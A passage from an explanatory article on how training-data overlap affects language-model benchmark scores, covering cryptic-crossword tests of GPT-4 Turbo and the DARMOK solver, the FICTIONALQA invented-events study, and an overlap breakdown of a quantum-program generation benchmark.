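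The comparison is imprecise because it uses only 200 new clues. GPT-4 Turbo solved 37 of them, or 18.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. It solved 18.7% of the old clues, a difference of 0.2 points with a 95% margin of error of almost 6 points. Recall could therefore account for nearly a third of the score on old clues without showing up in this test.

### Old answers in new clues

A cutoff date keeps copies of a test clue out of the training data, but setters reuse answers. "What we learn by accepting fixed award" could have first appeared in June 2024, years after a nearly identical clue ending in "established award" reached the web. A model that had stored the older clue could answer ROSETTE to the new one, just as T5 could on the random split.

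Saha and colleagues looked for duplicates, but their paper describes the check in two ways. The main text mentions comparing the new answers with 665,497 existing answers. The appendix describes a search for duplicate clues among the 665,497 clues of Cryptonite and the Guardian set. They found no duplicates for the new Guardian clues. They found two for the Lovatts clues and removed those two.

The appendix must be right. The total of 665,497 is the number of clues in the two datasets, which contain fewer than 146,000 different answers. More importantly, a search for repeated answers would have found many. On the Guardian's random split, at least 61% of the test clues have an answer that also occurs in training, and the two datasets together are several times as large as that training set. Even if only one new clue in fifty had a repeated answer, the chance of finding none among 200 clues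 would be less than 2%.

The test is therefore like a random split with exact duplicates removed. It provides some evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did not depend heavily on having read the same clue before. But it can't measure how much the model gained from other clues with the same answer, because those could help equally with old and new clues.

One could test only on new clues whose answers appear in no known archive, but those answers would mostly be rare, like the unseen answers in T5's random test set. Retraining avoided that problem for T5, but only OpenAI can retrain GPT-4 Turbo.

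The model's explanations are another kind of evidence. Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step about 100 of the new Lovatts clues, and three of them checked every step. It answered 65 clues correctly, but 17 of those answers had a factual or logical error in the explanation. For "Initially, any region extending around land", it claimed that the first letters of "any", "region", "extending" and "land" spell AREA, when they spell AREL. The model had probably found AREA some other way, perhaps from the definition "land" or from a similar clue.

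The 48 correct answers with sound explanations are better evidence of skill, though a model may find an answer first and write an explanation to fit it. Later tests by Chatterjee suggest that the written explanation is little guide to how newer models reach an answer. He had two models write the answer before or after the explanation and found no detectable difference in accuracy. Both models do most of their reasoning in a separate stage, before they write the explanation or the answer.

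Counting the letters in a word is simpler than solving a crossword clue, and the procedure should work equally well for any word. Llama 3 8B counted correctly for 92.6% of common vocabulary words but only 69.7% of random letter strings of the same lengths. GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.8% and 98.8%. Saha and colleagues suspect that models learn many word lengths from texts that state them, such as word lists. The random strings may also be harder because they are split into more tokens, so unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for the difference.

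### Near-perfect scores on new puzzles

By 2026, models solved cryptic crosswords so well that repeated answers could no longer explain most of their success. Chatterjee's solver, DARMOK, sends each clue to up to three language models. It accepts an answer if the models agree on it, if the most trusted model gave it, or if crossing words support it. It drops answers that conflict with stronger ones, then asks the models about the remaining clues again, adding the letters it has found. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, works on the whole puzzle at once in the background.

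Between 19 May and 9 October 2026, DARMOK attempted 132 *Times* puzzles with 3,876 clues. The latest cutoff of its models was 30 April. It solved 126 of the puzzles on the morning they appeared, which also rules out help from solutions posted later. It got 3,844 clues right (99.2%), got 5 wrong and left 27 blank. On 10 October it also solved all seven championship puzzles, with another 210 correct answers.

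GPT-6 Astra alone did just as well on the championship puzzles. Chatterjee gave it each complete puzzle in a single prompt, three times, and it made no mistakes in 21 attempts. The attempts cover only seven different puzzles, so he calculates that the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% on such puzzles. For DARMOK, the daily record is stronger evidence than the championship because it covers many more puzzles.

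The daily record doesn't exclude repeated answers any more than the Guardian test does. But DARMOK missed only 32 clues, and this limits how badly it can have done on new answers. If n is the share of clues whose answers had never appeared before, then even if every miss was on such a clue:

accuracy on new answers ≥ 1 − 32 / (3,876 × n)

In the American puzzles of June 2015, about 15% of the answers were new to a large database. If the same was true of these puzzles, DARMOK solved at least 94% of the clues with new answers. If only 5% were new, it still solved at least 83%. We can't set a similar minimum for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 18.5%, because all 37 of its correct answers could have been familiar.

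Much of this accuracy depends on crossing letters, which the earlier tests of single clues did not provide. Without crossing letters, Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 79.5% of a separate set of 463 *Times* clues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 70.6%. Answers counted only if they arrived in time and came with enough stated confidence. Claude timed out on 13% of the clues and Gemini on 25%. Of the answers that met both conditions, 95.0% of Claude's and 98.5% of Gemini's were correct. Both models are therefore far better than GPT-4 Turbo even on isolated clues, although the tests used clues from different newspapers.

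These results show that current models can apply what they have learned to clues they have never read, including most clues with new answers. They do not show how the models learned to do this. Chatterjee did not train the models himself, and the developers' data may have contained hundreds of thousands of old clues with explanations. T5 had to learn from a known set of clues, so its disjoint score measures how well a model can apply what it learned from that set to new answers.

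### Removing the lookup of past answers

DARMOK can also directly consult a list of answers, all from earlier *Times* puzzles. If a clue is still unsolved after several rounds and its known letters fit between 1 and 100 answers on the list, the solver includes those answers as suggestions in the next prompt.

Chatterjee tested DARMOK with and without this lookup on the 463 clues. It solved 461 with the lookup and 460 without it, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. It solved 13 fewer clues when the repeated attempts with crossing letters were removed. In the final version's daily record, the lookup round settled 6 of 1,261 clues.

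The list was therefore almost unnecessary, but removing it does not make the test answer-disjoint. The language models may have learned many of the same answers during pretraining, and GPT-6 Astra and the dictionary could still supply missing answers.

Chatterjee looked for recall of old clues in a different way, by dividing the 463 clues at Claude's cutoff of 31 January 2026. Gemini's cutoff was a year earlier, before any of the puzzles had appeared, so Gemini can serve as a control for difficulty:

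| Correct without crossing letters | Before Claude's cutoff (376 clues) | After it (87 clues) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.5% | 83.9% | +5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.9% | +6.5 |

Both models did better on the later clues. Gemini had read none of the puzzles, so the later ones were probably easier. If Claude had recalled the earlier ones, it should have improved less than Gemini. It did improve 1.1 points less, but there were only 87 later clues, so each score on them has a standard error of at least 4 points. Chatterjee concludes that Claude had no advantage from memorisation. The data rule out a very large advantage but are consistent with one of several points.

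*Mephisto* is a *Times* puzzle with obscure answers from *The Chambers Dictionary*. In ten of these puzzles from after its models' cutoffs, DARMOK solved 350 of 360 clues, left six blank and got four wrong. Three of the wrong answers were spelling variants that differed from the right answer in letters no crossing word could check. In one case, the wordplay gave CARD followed by A-MUM, for CARDAMUM, but the models wrote the everyday spelling CARDAMOM. In another, HALL, O and A gave HALLOA, but they wrote HOLLOA. The models apparently still favoured familiar words, although they could follow the wordplay almost everywhere else.

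### Invented events

With commercial models, researchers can only guess which related texts were in the training data. They can avoid this by inventing the facts. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write documents about 100 imaginary events, in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media and corporate reports, and to write questions about each document. To exclude questions answerable from general knowledge, the researchers had GPT-4o try each one without the document and used only those it could not answer.

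They then continued the pretraining of several open language models, with about 5% of each batch coming from the invented documents and the rest from ordinary web text. The models trained on the documents but never on the questions. The researchers could divide the documents in different ways:

| Split | What they held out | Crossword equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| By document | One document in each style for every event | Random: other clues for the same answer stay in training |
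| By event | Everything about a third of the events | Answer-disjoint: no clue for the answer is in training |

In the document split, a model can train on a news article about an event and then be tested on an encyclopedia entry about the same event. The event split prevents this by keeping all documents about an event on the same side of the split. Every model predicted the held-out text slightly better on the document split, as one would expect if related documents help.

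The questions gave a more surprising result. Each had four possible answers, and the researchers counted the one to which the model gave the highest rank. For Llama 3.1 8B on the event split, accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Held-out events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

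The model gained 13.4 points on the events it had read about and only 0.5 points less on the held-out events, about which it had read nothing. That difference is the best estimate of how much it gained from reading about those specific events, and given the number of questions, it could easily be zero. Without the held-out events, the whole gain would have looked like successful learning of the invented facts. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the improvement did come from the invented documents.

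The model may have learned what answers in this collection tend to look like. One held-out question is who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are Thomas Bright, "tie", "Western and Eastern", and a phrase about acoustics and psychology. Since only the first is a person's name, a model can get the question right by learning to pick names after "who", without having learned anything about the event. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and before training the model often ranked it first. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that the supposedly separate events overlap more than intended.

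T5 shows the opposite pattern, losing most of its score when no test answer occurred in training. The comparison is the same in both cases, and only the held-out groups let us tell the two patterns apart. A fixed list of four options also helps a model when the answer is new, because the model doesn't have to produce it.

The researchers also trained models on short fact sheets about the events instead of the documents. These models soon memorised the sheets almost completely, yet improved least on the questions. There were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models saw each one many more times, which may have contributed. Still, a contamination check that finds a fact in a model's training data is clearly not enough to conclude that the model can use it to answer a question.

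### One benchmark under four overlap views

Even when researchers know the training data, they often report a single score for a benchmark that overlaps with it. Guo and Huang (2026) give a more detailed report in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*. They fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights to write programs for quantum computers. Each test item describes a problem, and a program counts as correct if its structure matches that of a reference program.

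The researchers drew their items from a 400-item test set in which 8.5% of items were exact copies of training items and another 74.5% were variants of a training problem, for example with a different number of quantum bits. Each problem's identifier serves as the grouping key. For their main comparison, they chose 100 items on one family of optimisation problems, deliberately including more new problems than a random sample would.

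The experiment compared two versions of the model that started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps. One had learned to follow a short plan of the program's structure, which another model supplied in the prompt. The other had trained without plans and received none in its prompt.

| Test items | Number | Without plan | With plan | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
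| All | 100 | 55.0% | 78.0% | 23.0 |
| Problem occurs in some training set | 80 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 22.5 |
| Problem absent from the training sets they used | 46 | 50.0% | 73.9% | 23.9 |
| Problem absent from every training set in the collection | 20 | 35.0% | 60.0% | 25.0 |

Each version scores over 20 points lower on the 20 strictly new problems than on the 80 that occur in some training set. The benefit of the plan, however, stays between 22.5 and 25 points in every row. The rows therefore lead to the same conclusion about whether plans help, but to very different estimates of how often the model succeeds on a new problem.

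It is tempting to attribute the lower scores to recall, but the rows overlap, and separating them suggests another explanation. The collection has training sets that Guo and Huang did not use, and 26 of the problems occur only in those. The counts in the table imply these scores for three separate groups:

| Where the problem occurs | Number | Without plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a training set they used | 54 | 59% | 81% |
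| Only in other training sets | 26 | 62% | 85% |
| In no training set | 20 | 35% | 60% |

Neither version had trained on the middle group, yet both did at least as well on it as on problems from their own training data. Exposure during fine-tuning therefore cannot explain why scores on the last group were so much lower. Those 20 problems may be harder, or the low scores may be partly due to chance.

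The steady benefit is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference on the 20 strictly new problems runs from 0 to 50 points. Guo and Huang conclude that the results are evidence against simple recall of whole programs as the source of the benefit, but that the model could still have retained partial structures from related problems.
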